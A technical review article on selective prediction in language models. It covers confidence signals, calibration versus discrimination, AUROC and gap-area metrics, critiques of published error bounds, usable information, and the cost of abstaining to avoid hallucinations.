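# Built-in confidence signals and selective prediction in language models

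## What selective prediction is and where a confidence signal can come from

Selective prediction means letting a predictive system decline some questions so that the answers it does give are more reliable. The system assigns a confidence score to each candidate answer. If the score is high enough, it gives the answer; otherwise it abstains, by returning "don't know" or passing the question to a person. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace the idea to papers that Chow published in 1957 and 1970, when it was called classification with a reject option.

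Language models produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Their writing is just as fluent when they lack a fact as when they have it, so a reader can't tell from the tone whether an answer is right. A selective predictor built on a language model needs a quantity that is high when the model is right and low when it is wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether language models have a confidence signal. Some hold that the models cannot separate their errors from their knowledge, others that the models already have a signal and use it, and others that designers have to build one in. They disagree partly because "has a confidence signal" can mean several different things, and so can "a good confidence signal".

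### An answerer, a score and a threshold

A selective predictor consists of an answerer f, a confidence function κ, and a threshold θ. Given a question x, f produces an answer f(x), and κ assigns that answer a number κ(x). The predictor outputs f(x) if κ(x) ≥ θ and abstains otherwise. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied this scheme to deep networks, and most later work uses the same structure.

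Coverage and selective accuracy describe how the predictor behaves. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Selective risk is the share that are wrong, or one minus selective accuracy. An abstention lowers coverage but does not count as a wrong answer.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, seven of them correctly, with these confidence scores:

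| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |

If it has to answer everything, its accuracy is 70%. Three thresholds give three different systems:

| Threshold | Answered | Right | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Selective risk |
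|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 | 7 | 90% | 78% | 22% |
| 0.75 | 6 | 5 | 60% | 83% | 17% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 3 | 30% | 100% | 0% |

Moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest removes two errors but also four correct answers. A perfect ordering would have ranked all seven correct answers above the errors, so the model could have answered 70% of the questions without a mistake. A stricter threshold can also lower selective accuracy. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.85 removes two correct answers but keeps the wrong answer with confidence 0.88, so accuracy falls to 75% (three of four).

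To choose θ, Geifman and El-Yaniv sort a set of labelled examples by confidence, search for the threshold that keeps the error under a chosen target, and add a statistical bound so that the target holds with high probability on new data. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the right label would be missing from the network's top five guesses at most 2% of the time, while answering almost 60% of cases. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. They fitted only the rejection rule, using an already trained classifier. They remarked, without testing it, that the best performance probably requires training the two together, which is an early form of the case for built-in signals.

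### Calibration is not discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of success, so 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. A calibrated score can still be useless for selective prediction. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that assigns 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold either accepts all its answers or rejects them all, so the score can't help anyone choose which questions to answer.

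The model lacks discrimination, the tendency of correct answers to score higher than wrong ones. A model can also have good discrimination and poor calibration. If we halve every score in the ten-question example, calibration becomes very poor, with an average confidence of 0.38 against an accuracy of 70%. Selection doesn't change, because the order is the same, and thresholds of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.45 reproduce the second table exactly. More generally, Geifman and El-Yaniv note that a confidence function for selection has to rank answers coherently, but its absolute values don't matter. Recalibrating a model after training therefore often does little for selection. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, observe that the usual monotone methods rescale the scores but rarely reorder them.

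Calibration is still useful for choosing a threshold, although discrimination determines how good the results can be at any given threshold. Anyone who wants to set a rule in advance, such as "answer only when at least 90% sure", without labelled data to tune it on, needs scores that match how often the answers are right. Psychologists who study people's confidence in their own decisions make a similar distinction between sensitivity (how well people tell their right answers from their wrong ones) and bias (a general tendency to give high or low ratings).

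The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model that gives every answer a score of 0.6 has an AUROC of 0.5.

We can calculate the AUROC for the ten questions by hand. The seven correct answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Three correct answers have higher confidence than the wrong answer at 0.88, five than the one at 0.70, and all seven than the one at 0.40. The correct answer therefore has higher confidence in 15 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.71.

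Two models can have the same AUROC but different selective accuracy. A second model might also get seven of ten questions right, but with its errors ranked second, ninth and tenth by confidence. It ranks the correct answer above the wrong one in 1 + 7 + 7 = 15 of the 21 pairs, the same as the first model. On its three most confident answers, the second model is right two times in three, while the first is right every time. On the top eight, the second scores 88% and the first 75%. A user who can't tolerate confident mistakes would pick the first model, and one who wants to discard a few of the worst answers would pick the second. AUROC also doesn't measure how many questions a model gets right overall. A claim about selective prediction therefore needs coverage and selective accuracy as well as AUROC.

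### Five places to look for a signal

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) sort several dozen methods into four families: token probabilities, agreement between outputs, internal states, and self-checking. A discussion of built-in signals also needs a separate category for signals trained into the system.

**Token probability.** At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the product of the probabilities of the tokens in an answer is the probability of the whole answer. Long answers have low products even when they are correct, so the usual score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a product of 0.65 and a score of 0.87. This score mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the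 wording. If a model puts nearly all its probability on Paris as the capital of France, it may still split that probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which lowers the score of both.

**Agreement among sampled answers** can serve as a confidence signal. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation. The simplest measure of agreement, as *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines it, is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers that mean the same thing in different words. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample ten answers, put two answers in one cluster if each entails the other, and compute the entropy over clusters, −Σ p ln p, where p is a cluster's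 share of the answers. If eight answers mean one thing and two mean another, the entropy is 0.50; if the ten split evenly into five meanings, it is 1.61. Low entropy counts as confidence, so the method misses a mistake that the model makes every time.

**Stated confidence** is the number a model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. A related signal, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the token "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true.

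A **probe** is a small model, often a logistic regression, that predicts whether a language model's answer is correct from its hidden activations (the vectors of numbers it computes on the way to each token). A researcher fits the probe on activations recorded from answers already marked right or wrong. Probes depend on their training examples. When Farquhar and colleagues tested one on a different dataset from the one they fitted it on, its performance dropped.

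**Trained confidence signals.** A model can be trained to produce an extra output that estimates correctness, to use a special token whose probability serves as the confidence, or to state its confidence accurately as a number. An early example outside language is *SelectiveNet* (2019), an image classifier that learned to predict and to reject jointly. For language models, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how researchers in 2022 fine-tuned GPT-3 to append a probability to each answer, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the target.

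Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model minimises its expected penalty by stating its true chance of being correct. If that chance is p and the model states r, the expected penalty is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which is smallest at r = p. In the GPT-3 case, however, the target was the model's average accuracy over groups of similar questions. A model could match that target exactly by learning how often it answers each type of question correctly, without being able to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones within a type.

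How do the five compare? Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.70 for P(True), and 0.69 both for plain entropy over token sequences and for a probe. Those were models of the LLaMA 2 generation, and P(True) improved with model size, so the order may well differ for current systems. The practical demands differ too:

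| Signal | Extra answers to generate | What one needs | Built in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | none | token probabilities | no |
| Agreement among samples | several | text, sometimes token probabilities | no |
| Stated confidence, by prompting | none | text | no |
| Probe | none | activations and marked answers | no |
| Trained head, token or report | none | control over training, and marked answers | yes |

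A built-in confidence signal is one that a system's developers designed or trained it to produce. Token probabilities don't qualify, although every language model has them, because they exist to generate text and nobody trained them to track whether an answer is true. Sampling doesn't qualify because it happens outside the model, and neither does a probe, which is added afterward and leaves the model unchanged. Stated confidence is built in if developers trained it against correctness, by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but not if a user simply asks for a number. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) lists several recent attempts at such training. Built-in signals can also overlap with probes, since a correctness head trained on top of a frozen model is mathematically a probe that developers include in the product.

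### First-order and second-order confidence

The five sources differ in how one computes them. Decision neuroscience offers another way to classify them, by where their information comes from. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, model a person who must judge whether a stimulus is moving left or right. The true direction, d, is −1 for left and +1 for right. The person has a noisy internal sample, X_act, centred on d, and answers "right" if the sample is above zero.

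A first-order system computes its confidence from the same sample it uses to choose. If the noise has variance σ² and both directions are equally likely, the probability that the choice is correct is 1/(1 + exp(−2|X_act|/σ²)). This can never fall below one half, because the system always chooses the option the evidence favours. It can therefore have low confidence in a choice, but it cannot detect that it has just made a mistake, whereas people can, often within moments of pressing the wrong button.

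The simplest way for confidence in a choice to fall below 0.5 is for more evidence to arrive after the choice. With σ = 1 and a first sample of +0.2, the person answers "right" with confidence 0.60. If a second, independent sample is −1, the combined evidence favors "left", and confidence in "right" drops to 0.17.

In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, the part that rates confidence has its own sample, X_conf, which is only partly correlated with X_act, and it has no access to X_act itself. It therefore uses the choice itself as evidence, along with X_conf. In one of their simulations, X_conf is exactly zero, favouring neither direction, but confidence is still about 0.7 because the rating takes into account that choices are usually right. The model predicts that people should tell their right answers from their wrong ones better after acting than before, and the human experiments in *Action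 information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* fit that prediction.

The benefit depends on how noisy the evaluation is and how independent it is of the choice. If the two samples are equally noisy and perfectly correlated, the model reduces to the first-order one. If X_conf is accurate and only weakly correlated with X_act, the confidence rating can draw on more information than the choice did, and self-assessment can be better than performance.

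Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to language models in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. Token probability is the first-order signal. If the model always picks its most probable token, the signal that selected the answer also favours it over the alternatives. Agreement among samples is arguably first-order too, since repeated sampling is another way of measuring the distribution that generated the answer. A second-order signal would come from processing that happens after the answer is complete and can use both the question and the answer. Kumaran and colleagues liken this to recalling the wrong name and then recognising that it is wrong.

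Selective prediction does not strictly need second-order confidence. Abstaining well requires ranking answers to different questions, and a first-order signal can do that because probabilities tend to be lower on questions that are hard for the model. In Kumaran and colleagues' trivia experiment with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, token probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.74 for stated confidence. Second-order confidence helps with answers that are fluent and probable but false. A built-in signal is not necessarily second-order, because a trained head could learn only to repeat the token probabilities.

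### Four things a sceptic might deny

"Language models lack usable internal uncertainty signals" is a sentence that people on different sides can read in at least four ways. Someone who asserts it may be denying that a signal is:

1. *Encoded.* One can read something about the correctness of an answer from the model's internals. A probe that beats chance on new questions is enough to establish this.
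2. *Additional.* The internals carry information about correctness that the outputs (the text, the token probabilities, the stated confidence) do not. To show it, one has to add the internal signal to a predictor that already has the outputs, and see an improvement.
3. *Used.* The signal drives what the model does, such as whether it hedges, abstains or revises. Correlation won't settle this; someone has to change the signal and watch the behaviour change.
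4. *Sufficient.* The signal is strong enough for selection close to the ideal, with few errors let through and few correct answers thrown away.

Additional information has to be encoded, but otherwise these claims mostly do not imply one another. A signal can be encoded but unused. For example, at some positions in Gemma, Kumaran and colleagues could decode whether the model would endorse its own answer, yet restoring the activations there did nothing to repair the error detection they had deliberately broken. A signal could be sufficient without being additional if token probabilities alone separated right answers from wrong ones. It could also be sufficient but unused by the model, if an outside program read it and withheld likely wrong answers that the model would otherwise have given.

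Yona and colleagues accept that researchers can extract well-calibrated scores from current models. They doubt that any such score separates truth from error sharply enough, so they deny the fourth claim. A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 doesn't refute them and may even support their view. Building in a signal affects only the third claim, and only if the designer makes the abstention rule depend on the signal, so that the system uses it by construction. Researchers would still have to measure whether the signal is sufficient.

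## What perfect selective prediction would be, and what keeps systems below it

An ideal selective predictor accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. Its performance depends only on the model's full-coverage accuracy a, which is the share of questions the model gets right when it answers all of them. Up to coverage a, the ideal predictor makes no mistakes. Beyond that, only wrong answers are left to accept, so its selective accuracy at coverage c falls to a/c.

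### The oracle curve and the gap below it

This curve is the perfect-ordering oracle. With a = 0.7, the oracle is right seven times in eight at 80% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot define the selective classification gap, Δ(c), as the oracle's selective accuracy minus the system's at the same coverage. For the ten questions of the earlier example, with errors ranked fourth, seventh and tenth by confidence, the gap looks like this:

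| Coverage | 10–30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| System | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is widest at 70% coverage, where the oracle has accepted every correct answer and no wrong ones. It is always zero at full coverage, because every answer is accepted regardless of how they are ranked.

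The gap area (also known as excess AURC) is the average gap over all coverage levels, which here is 0.10. The second model in the earlier example, with errors ranked second, ninth and tenth, had the same AUROC of 0.71, but its gap area is 0.16. A confident mistake raises the gap area more because it lowers selective accuracy at every small coverage level.

If confidence is unrelated to correctness, selective accuracy equals the model's overall accuracy *a* at every coverage, and the gap area is −*a* ln *a*. That is 0.25 for a model with 70% accuracy and 0.09 for one with 90%. A more accurate model will therefore usually have a smaller gap area even if its confidence is pure noise, so a shrinking gap is not by itself evidence that confidence tracks correctness better.

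### Five sources of the gap

Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms. They work with yes/no labels. Let η(x) be the probability that the true label of input x is "yes", and η_h(x) the probability that the classifier's prediction for x is correct. If the classifier predicts "yes", η_h equals η, and if it predicts "no", η_h equals 1 − η. The terms at coverage c are:

- *Bayes noise*, the average of 1 − max(η, 1 − η) over the accepted inputs. This is the error rate of the best possible classifier. If annotators split 60–40 over an image, no classifier can match a random annotator's label more than 60% of the time.
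- *Approximation error*, the average of |η_h − η| over the accepted inputs. Rabanser and Papernot intend it to capture a model that is too weak to represent the best rule.
- *Ranking error*, the average of η_h over the inputs most likely to be right, minus its average over the inputs the system actually accepted. Both sets make up a share c of all inputs.
- *Sampling noise*, which is proportional to √(log(1/δ)/n) for n test examples and a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ. Four times as many examples halve it.
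- *Everything practical*, mainly training that stops short of the optimum and distribution shift (test data that differ from the training data). Tied scores and a threshold chosen on too few examples add a little more.

The approximation term's name is misleading, because the term can be large even when the prediction is perfect. Suppose the true label is certainly "no" and the classifier predicts "no". Then η is 0 and η_h is 1, so |η_h − η| is 1, its largest possible value. The bound still holds but gives very little information, because no gap can exceed 1.

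When the classifier predicts "yes", the approximation term has the opposite fault, because it is zero no matter how bad the prediction is. Suppose a classifier says "yes" to every input, and "yes" has a 30% chance of being right on each. At 30% coverage, the oracle is always right and the system is right 30% of the time, so the gap is 0.7. But Bayes noise is 0.3, the approximation term is 0, and the ranking error is 0 because the classifier is equally likely to be right on every input. The terms sum to only 0.3, so the bound fails. The proof wrongly infers from an average η_h of a that a share a of the inputs must have η_h = 1, when in this example none do.

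One could repair the term by measuring how far the prediction falls short of the best one, max(η, 1 − η) − η_h. That gives 0.4 here and brings the sum to 0.7, as it should. But Bayes noise and the repaired term then always add up to the selective risk, which the gap can't exceed anyway. The five terms are still a good checklist of things that go wrong, but they don't add up to the gap.

What survives is an exact split into two parts, which appears as a line in Rabanser and Papernot's proof:

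Δ(c) = ranking error + (oracle accuracy at c − average η_h over the best-ranked share c)

The second part of the gap remains even if the system ranks its answers perfectly by their probability of being correct. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 50% of the time on the other half, so a = 0.7, and its confidence scores don't distinguish the halves. At 50% coverage, the oracle's accuracy on the answered questions is 1.0, the best ranking by probability gives 0.9, and the system gets 0.7. A better confidence score could recover 0.2 of the 0.3 gap between the system and the oracle. Removing the last 0.1 requires a more accurate model, or information that separates right from wrong answers within the first half.

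### Rescaling scores and reordering them

Halving every score in the ten-question example did not change the selection, because the order stayed the same. For the same reason, any strictly increasing recalibration leaves the ranking error and the whole gap unchanged.

Temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method, is a slight exception. It divides all of a model's logits (the raw scores that it turns into probabilities) by one number T. This can change how questions rank by top probability when there are three or more options, but not when there are two. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of two inputs with logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). Their top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3, so the second input then ranks higher. Such swaps need closely matched logits, and their effect on selection is small.

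Some recalibration methods make the ranking of answers worse. Histogram binning gives every score in an interval the same value, which leaves the choice among tied answers to chance. Vector scaling can reorder answers. Rabanser and Papernot advise against both methods because earlier work found that they lower AUROC.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) compares four approaches on CIFAR-100, a test with 100 classes of small images. The baseline uses the network's highest class probability as its confidence. The other three are temperature scaling, self-adaptive training (which trains the network with an extra "abstain" class), and an ensemble of five separately trained networks. Calibration error here is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

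| Network | Measure | Baseline | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Gap area | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| | Calibration error | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Gap area | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | Calibration error | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Gap area | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
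| | Calibration error | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

The clearest case is the small network, where temperature scaling removed nearly all the calibration error but barely reduced the gap. Self-adaptive training left the network badly calibrated, though with a slightly smaller gap.

Self-adaptive training is the only built-in signal in this comparison, and it narrowed the gap by 6% to 15%. The ensemble did better on all three networks, although it takes five times as much compute to train and run. Neither result isolates the effect of better ranking, because both methods can also change full-coverage accuracy, as Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge. Gap area tends to fall when accuracy rises, so some of the improvement may come from networks making fewer mistakes. Fewer mistakes may also explain part of the drop in gap area from 0.086 with the small network to 0.033 with ResNet-18, which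 Rabanser and Papernot attribute to greater capacity.

### When a second head predicts the model's errors

A direct way to look for ranking error is to train a second predictor to guess where the model fails. If it does this better than the model's own confidence, that confidence is missing information about where the model fails. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan et al., 2025) analyzes what such a success implies.

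If a model outputs a probability p that the label is 1, and the loss is squared error, then its output implies an estimate of its own loss, p(1 − p). At p = 0.8 the estimate is 0.16, while the actual loss is 0.04 if the label turns out to be 1 and 0.64 if it is 0. A loss predictor also estimates the actual loss, and its *advantage* is how much lower its mean squared error is than that of the model's estimate.

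The argument rests on an identity. For squared error, the actual loss minus the model's estimate always equals (y − p)(1 − 2p), where y is the label. At p = 0.8 this gives −0.12 for a label of 1 and +0.48 for a label of 0, matching the figures above. So anyone who can tell that the loss on some group of inputs will exceed 0.16 can also tell that p is too high there, and could correct it. Gollakota and colleagues prove the general version: a loss predictor has an advantage exactly when the model is miscalibrated on some subgroup that the loss predictor can identify. (At p = 0.5 the loss is 0.25 whatever the label, so a loss predictor can learn nothing there.)

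So if a network has one head for answers and another for expected loss, either the loss head adds little to what the answer head's own probabilities imply, or the answer head is not as good as it could be. For a fully trained classifier, Gollakota and colleagues regard the first outcome as the ideal. A loss head may still improve the answer head during training, and it can have a lasting advantage if it sees information that the answer head lacks, such as a doctor's notes alongside an X-ray.

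An advantage doesn't always mean a ranking error, though. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 70% of the time, a second head that always predicts a 30% chance of error has an advantage of 0.04 on right-or-wrong loss. But it gives every answer the same score, so it can't improve selection. An advantage reveals misranking only if it remains after the best increasing recalibration of the model's confidence. In the example with two halves, a confidence of 0.7 on every answer is perfectly calibrated, and a head that distinguishes the halves still gains 0.04. This gain comes from better ordering and accompanies the ranking error of 0.2 at 50% coverage.

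Rabanser and Papernot try to turn this into a guarantee. They claim that the ranking error at any coverage is at most √(2A), where A is the largest advantage any loss predictor achieves. This limit holds in the two-halves example, where it is 0.28, but it fails at low coverage because the proof drops a factor of 1/c, where c is the coverage. Suppose a model is certain to be right on 1% of questions and is right half the time on the rest, and its confidence score doesn't distinguish the two groups. At 1% coverage, the best ranking would select only correct answers, while the system is right about half the time, so the ranking error is 0.495. The largest possible advantage, averaged over all questions, is only 0.0025, which makes the claimed limit 0.07. A system can also be far from the oracle even when no loss predictor has an advantage. If every answer has a 70% chance of being right, no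 loss predictor can gain anything, but the gap at 70% coverage is still 0.3.

Experiments by Gollakota and colleagues fit this general pattern. They trained four kinds of loss predictor for six kinds of model, using two tabular datasets on credit default and bank marketing. The loss predictors had the largest advantages on models with the worst subgroup calibration, and negligible advantages on logistic regression, random forests and neural networks.

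Rabanser and Papernot trained a small head on the internal features of ResNet-18 image classifiers, using a held-out fifth of the training data, and tracked the head's advantage as the classifier trained. The advantage stayed near zero on CIFAR-10, an easier test with ten classes. On CIFAR-100 it grew large for the baseline and the temperature-scaled network, but not for self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On a dataset of car models, it stayed near zero only for the ensemble. Part of the advantage could still come from miscalibration rather than misranking, since temperature scaling had only reduced ResNet-18's calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 0.052 to 0.045.

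### Scale, noise and distribution shift

Most of these results concern image classifiers. Rabanser and Papernot also ran a small study with the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). The confidence score was the probability of the first answer token. The last two columns compare each gap area with −a ln a, the gap area for a score unrelated to correctness.

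| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | Gap area | Gap area of a useless score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Challenge, 12B | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 0.35 |
| MMLU, 4B | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 0.35 |
| MMLU, 12B | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 0.37 |

Rabanser and Papernot correctly conclude that greater capacity reduces the gap to perfect selective prediction. The larger model's gap is smaller because it gets more questions right. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as the smaller model's does, so its gap is no smaller relative to the gap a useless confidence score would leave.

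They also split MMLU by how much people and language models agreed on the answers, using low agreement as a stand-in for Bayes noise. With the 4B model, the gap area was 0.018 on the quarter with the most agreement and 0.316 on the quarter with the least. A useless score has a gap area of at most 0.368 at any accuracy a (the maximum of −a ln a), so on the low-agreement quarter the model's confidence closed at most a seventh of the distance between a useless score and the oracle. Low agreement may not always reflect noise, though. People and models may disagree about a question because its answer key is wrong or its wording is ambiguous, but they may also disagree because it is hard, in which case a better model could still answer it and a better signal could flag the errors.

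In a third comparison on the 4B model, temperature scaling lowered calibration error but did not narrow the gap. An ensemble of five fine-tuned copies reduced both.

Distribution shift widened the gap in every test Rabanser ran. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the gap area was 0.004 on clean test images and 0.106 on images with the most severe blur, noise and other corruption. The gap also grew for a cancer detector tested on tissue images from a different hospital. Corruption also lowers accuracy, which would enlarge the gap area even if the scores ranked predictions just as well. Still, the increase is large, and a threshold that a developer sets on clean data offers little protection if the scores become less reliable at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones on later data.

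### Information that exists and information one can use

The analysis above treats the probability that an answer is right as a property of the question, which is odd for factual questions. The capital of Australia is fixed, and a model that always picks its most probable token always gives the same answer, which is either right or wrong. So η_h is 0 or 1 for every question, the second part of the exact split is zero, and the whole gap is ranking error.

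The question fully determines whether the model will answer it correctly, so in the ordinary information-theoretic sense, no information needed for perfect selection is missing. The model's activations also determine this, provided they differ from question to question. The claim that activations contain information about correctness is therefore true of almost any model, even one with no self-knowledge. A lookup table recording whether the model answers each question correctly would achieve perfect selection, but building it requires already knowing all the answers.

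A real system is constrained by what a bounded readout can learn from a limited number of marked examples. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) gives a way to measure this. Its motivating example is an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans but is useless to an opponent who can't decrypt it. The paper therefore defines information relative to a family V of predictors that an observer can use, such as all logistic regressions. The *usable information* that X carries about Y for this family is how much the family's lowest average log loss in predicting Y falls when its predictors can use X. With no restriction on the family, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

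Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1 at random, and the model's answer is right exactly when they have the same sign. Together they determine whether the answer is right, so they carry one full bit of information about correctness. A logistic regression on the two values can do no better than guess, because neither value alone predicts correctness, so the usable information for that family of predictors is zero. A small neural network that can multiply the values recovers the full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations in general. It also describes a conditional version, which measures the usable information in one variable beyond what another already provides. This makes precise the claim that a signal adds information beyond a model's outputs.

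Processing can raise usable information. If a network stores the product of the two activations in a third, a logistic regression can read off the whole bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this doesn't violate the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a variable can't add information to it, because the new feature only makes existing information easier to use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) compares it to decrypting the message. Training a confidence signal into a model could help in the same way, by making existing information about the model's errors accessible to a simple readout, even if the training adds no new information.

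For a model with 70% accuracy, knowing exactly which answers are right provides 0.88 bits of information per question. In the two-halves example, a readout that distinguishes the halves provides 0.15 bits, a sixth of that, and has an AUROC of 0.74. Kumaran and colleagues measured a similar AUROC, 0.76, for token probabilities in Gemma, so a signal with an AUROC in this range can capture only a small part of the available information. The remaining errors may have no pattern that a readout could learn. For example, which birth years a model gets wrong may depend on accidents of its training data, and a few thousand marked answers about other people won't reveal which ones those are.

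The exact split still holds if η_h(x) stands for the best estimate of correctness that a given family of readouts can make. The second part then reappears and consists of the errors that no readout in the family can separate from correct answers. It also reappears when the model samples its answers at random and the score depends only on the question. If each sampled answer has a 70% chance of being right, no score computed beforehand can distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones, but a score computed afterwards from both the question and the answer doesn't have this limit.

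### Perfect error detection would raise accuracy

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions with 75% accuracy and has a perfect internal error signal. It could match the oracle by abstaining on the quarter of questions it gets wrong. It could also get every question right by switching its answer whenever the signal indicates an error. A model that stays at 75% accuracy with such a signal is failing to use it. Gollakota and colleagues found the same tension between a good answer head and an informative loss head.

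Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with k options, and let q be the probability that its answer is right, given its confidence signal. If q were below 1/k, switching to one of the other options at random would be right more often. For example, with four options and q = 0.1, a random switch is right 30% of the time. So a model that already uses its confidence signal to choose its answers has q of at least 1/k on every question.

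This puts a ceiling on AUROC. For a given accuracy a, discrimination is best when the values of q lie as far apart as possible, with some answers certain (q = 1) and the rest pure guesses (q = 1/k). At 75% accuracy with two options, half the answers must be certain and half guesses. Two thirds of the correct answers are then certain ones, which outrank every error. The other third are lucky guesses, which tie with the errors and count half. AUROC is 2/3 + 1/6 = 0.833. In general the ceiling is

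1 − (1 − a) / (2a(k − 1))

| Accuracy | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.963 |
| 75% | 0.833 | 0.944 | 0.981 |
| 90% | 0.944 | 0.981 | 0.994 |

At a fixed accuracy below 100%, the ceiling approaches 1 only as the number of options grows without limit, as it effectively does for open-ended questions. For example, a model can detect that its name for a minor historical figure is wrong without being able to produce the right one. On open-ended questions, a model could therefore abstain on exactly the questions it would get wrong without being able to answer any more of them correctly.

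A system can exceed the ceiling if its signal arrives too late to affect the answer, as evidence received after a choice does in Fleming and Daw's model. The signal then contains information that the system could have used to revise its answer. Anyone comparing two systems at equal accuracy on multiple-choice questions therefore has to decide whether the systems may change their answers after checking them.

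The same reasoning sets a minimum gap area for the Gemma results. On MMLU, with four options per question, the gap area of an answerer that uses its own signal can't fall below about 0.041 at the 4B model's accuracy or 0.014 at the 12B model's. Subtracting these from the measured 0.107 and 0.082 leaves 0.066 for the 4B model and 0.068 for the 12B model, so the remainder is no smaller for the larger model. A better confidence signal could remove at most this much without also making the model more accurate.

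## The case that language models cannot separate their errors from their knowledge

Yona and colleagues limit their argument to short factual questions that have one clear answer and that a model must answer without searching the web. They concentrate on rare facts, such as which American television station first showed a particular Canadian reality series. A model can improve on such questions by storing more facts or by better distinguishing the facts it has stored from those it hasn't. Yona and colleagues argue that most progress so far has come from storing more facts, and that making this distinction better may be inherently hard.

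In the previous section's terms, teaching a model new facts raises its full-coverage accuracy, while making it more aware of what it knows reduces its ranking error. A model that gets 90% of questions right instead of 70% makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be just as hard to tell apart from its correct answers. A developer who wants to eliminate them then has to withhold many correct answers too. Yona and colleagues call this loss the "utility tax" and say that developers are often unwilling to accept it, so models keep answering and hallucinating.

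### What it costs to remove errors

To estimate the tax, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for the correct answers from a Beta(1.8, 1.0) distribution, skewed towards high scores, and for the wrong answers from a Beta(1.0, 1.3) distribution, skewed towards low ones. They chose these shapes to imitate the confidence profile that Nakkiran and colleagues reported for language models in 2025. The two distributions overlap heavily, giving an AUROC of 0.71.

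They then recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from scores to observed accuracy that never decreases. This made calibration nearly perfect, so any remaining difficulty had to come from the overlap. They moved a threshold from 0 to 1 and recorded the share of all questions that the system answered correctly and the share it answered wrongly.

This system answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and 25 incorrectly. A confidence threshold that rejects 20 of the 25 wrong answers, leaving 5, also rejects 39 of the 75 correct ones, or 52%. With an AUROC of 0.85, the share of correct answers rejected is about 28%, and it falls below 5% only when the AUROC is 0.95 or more.

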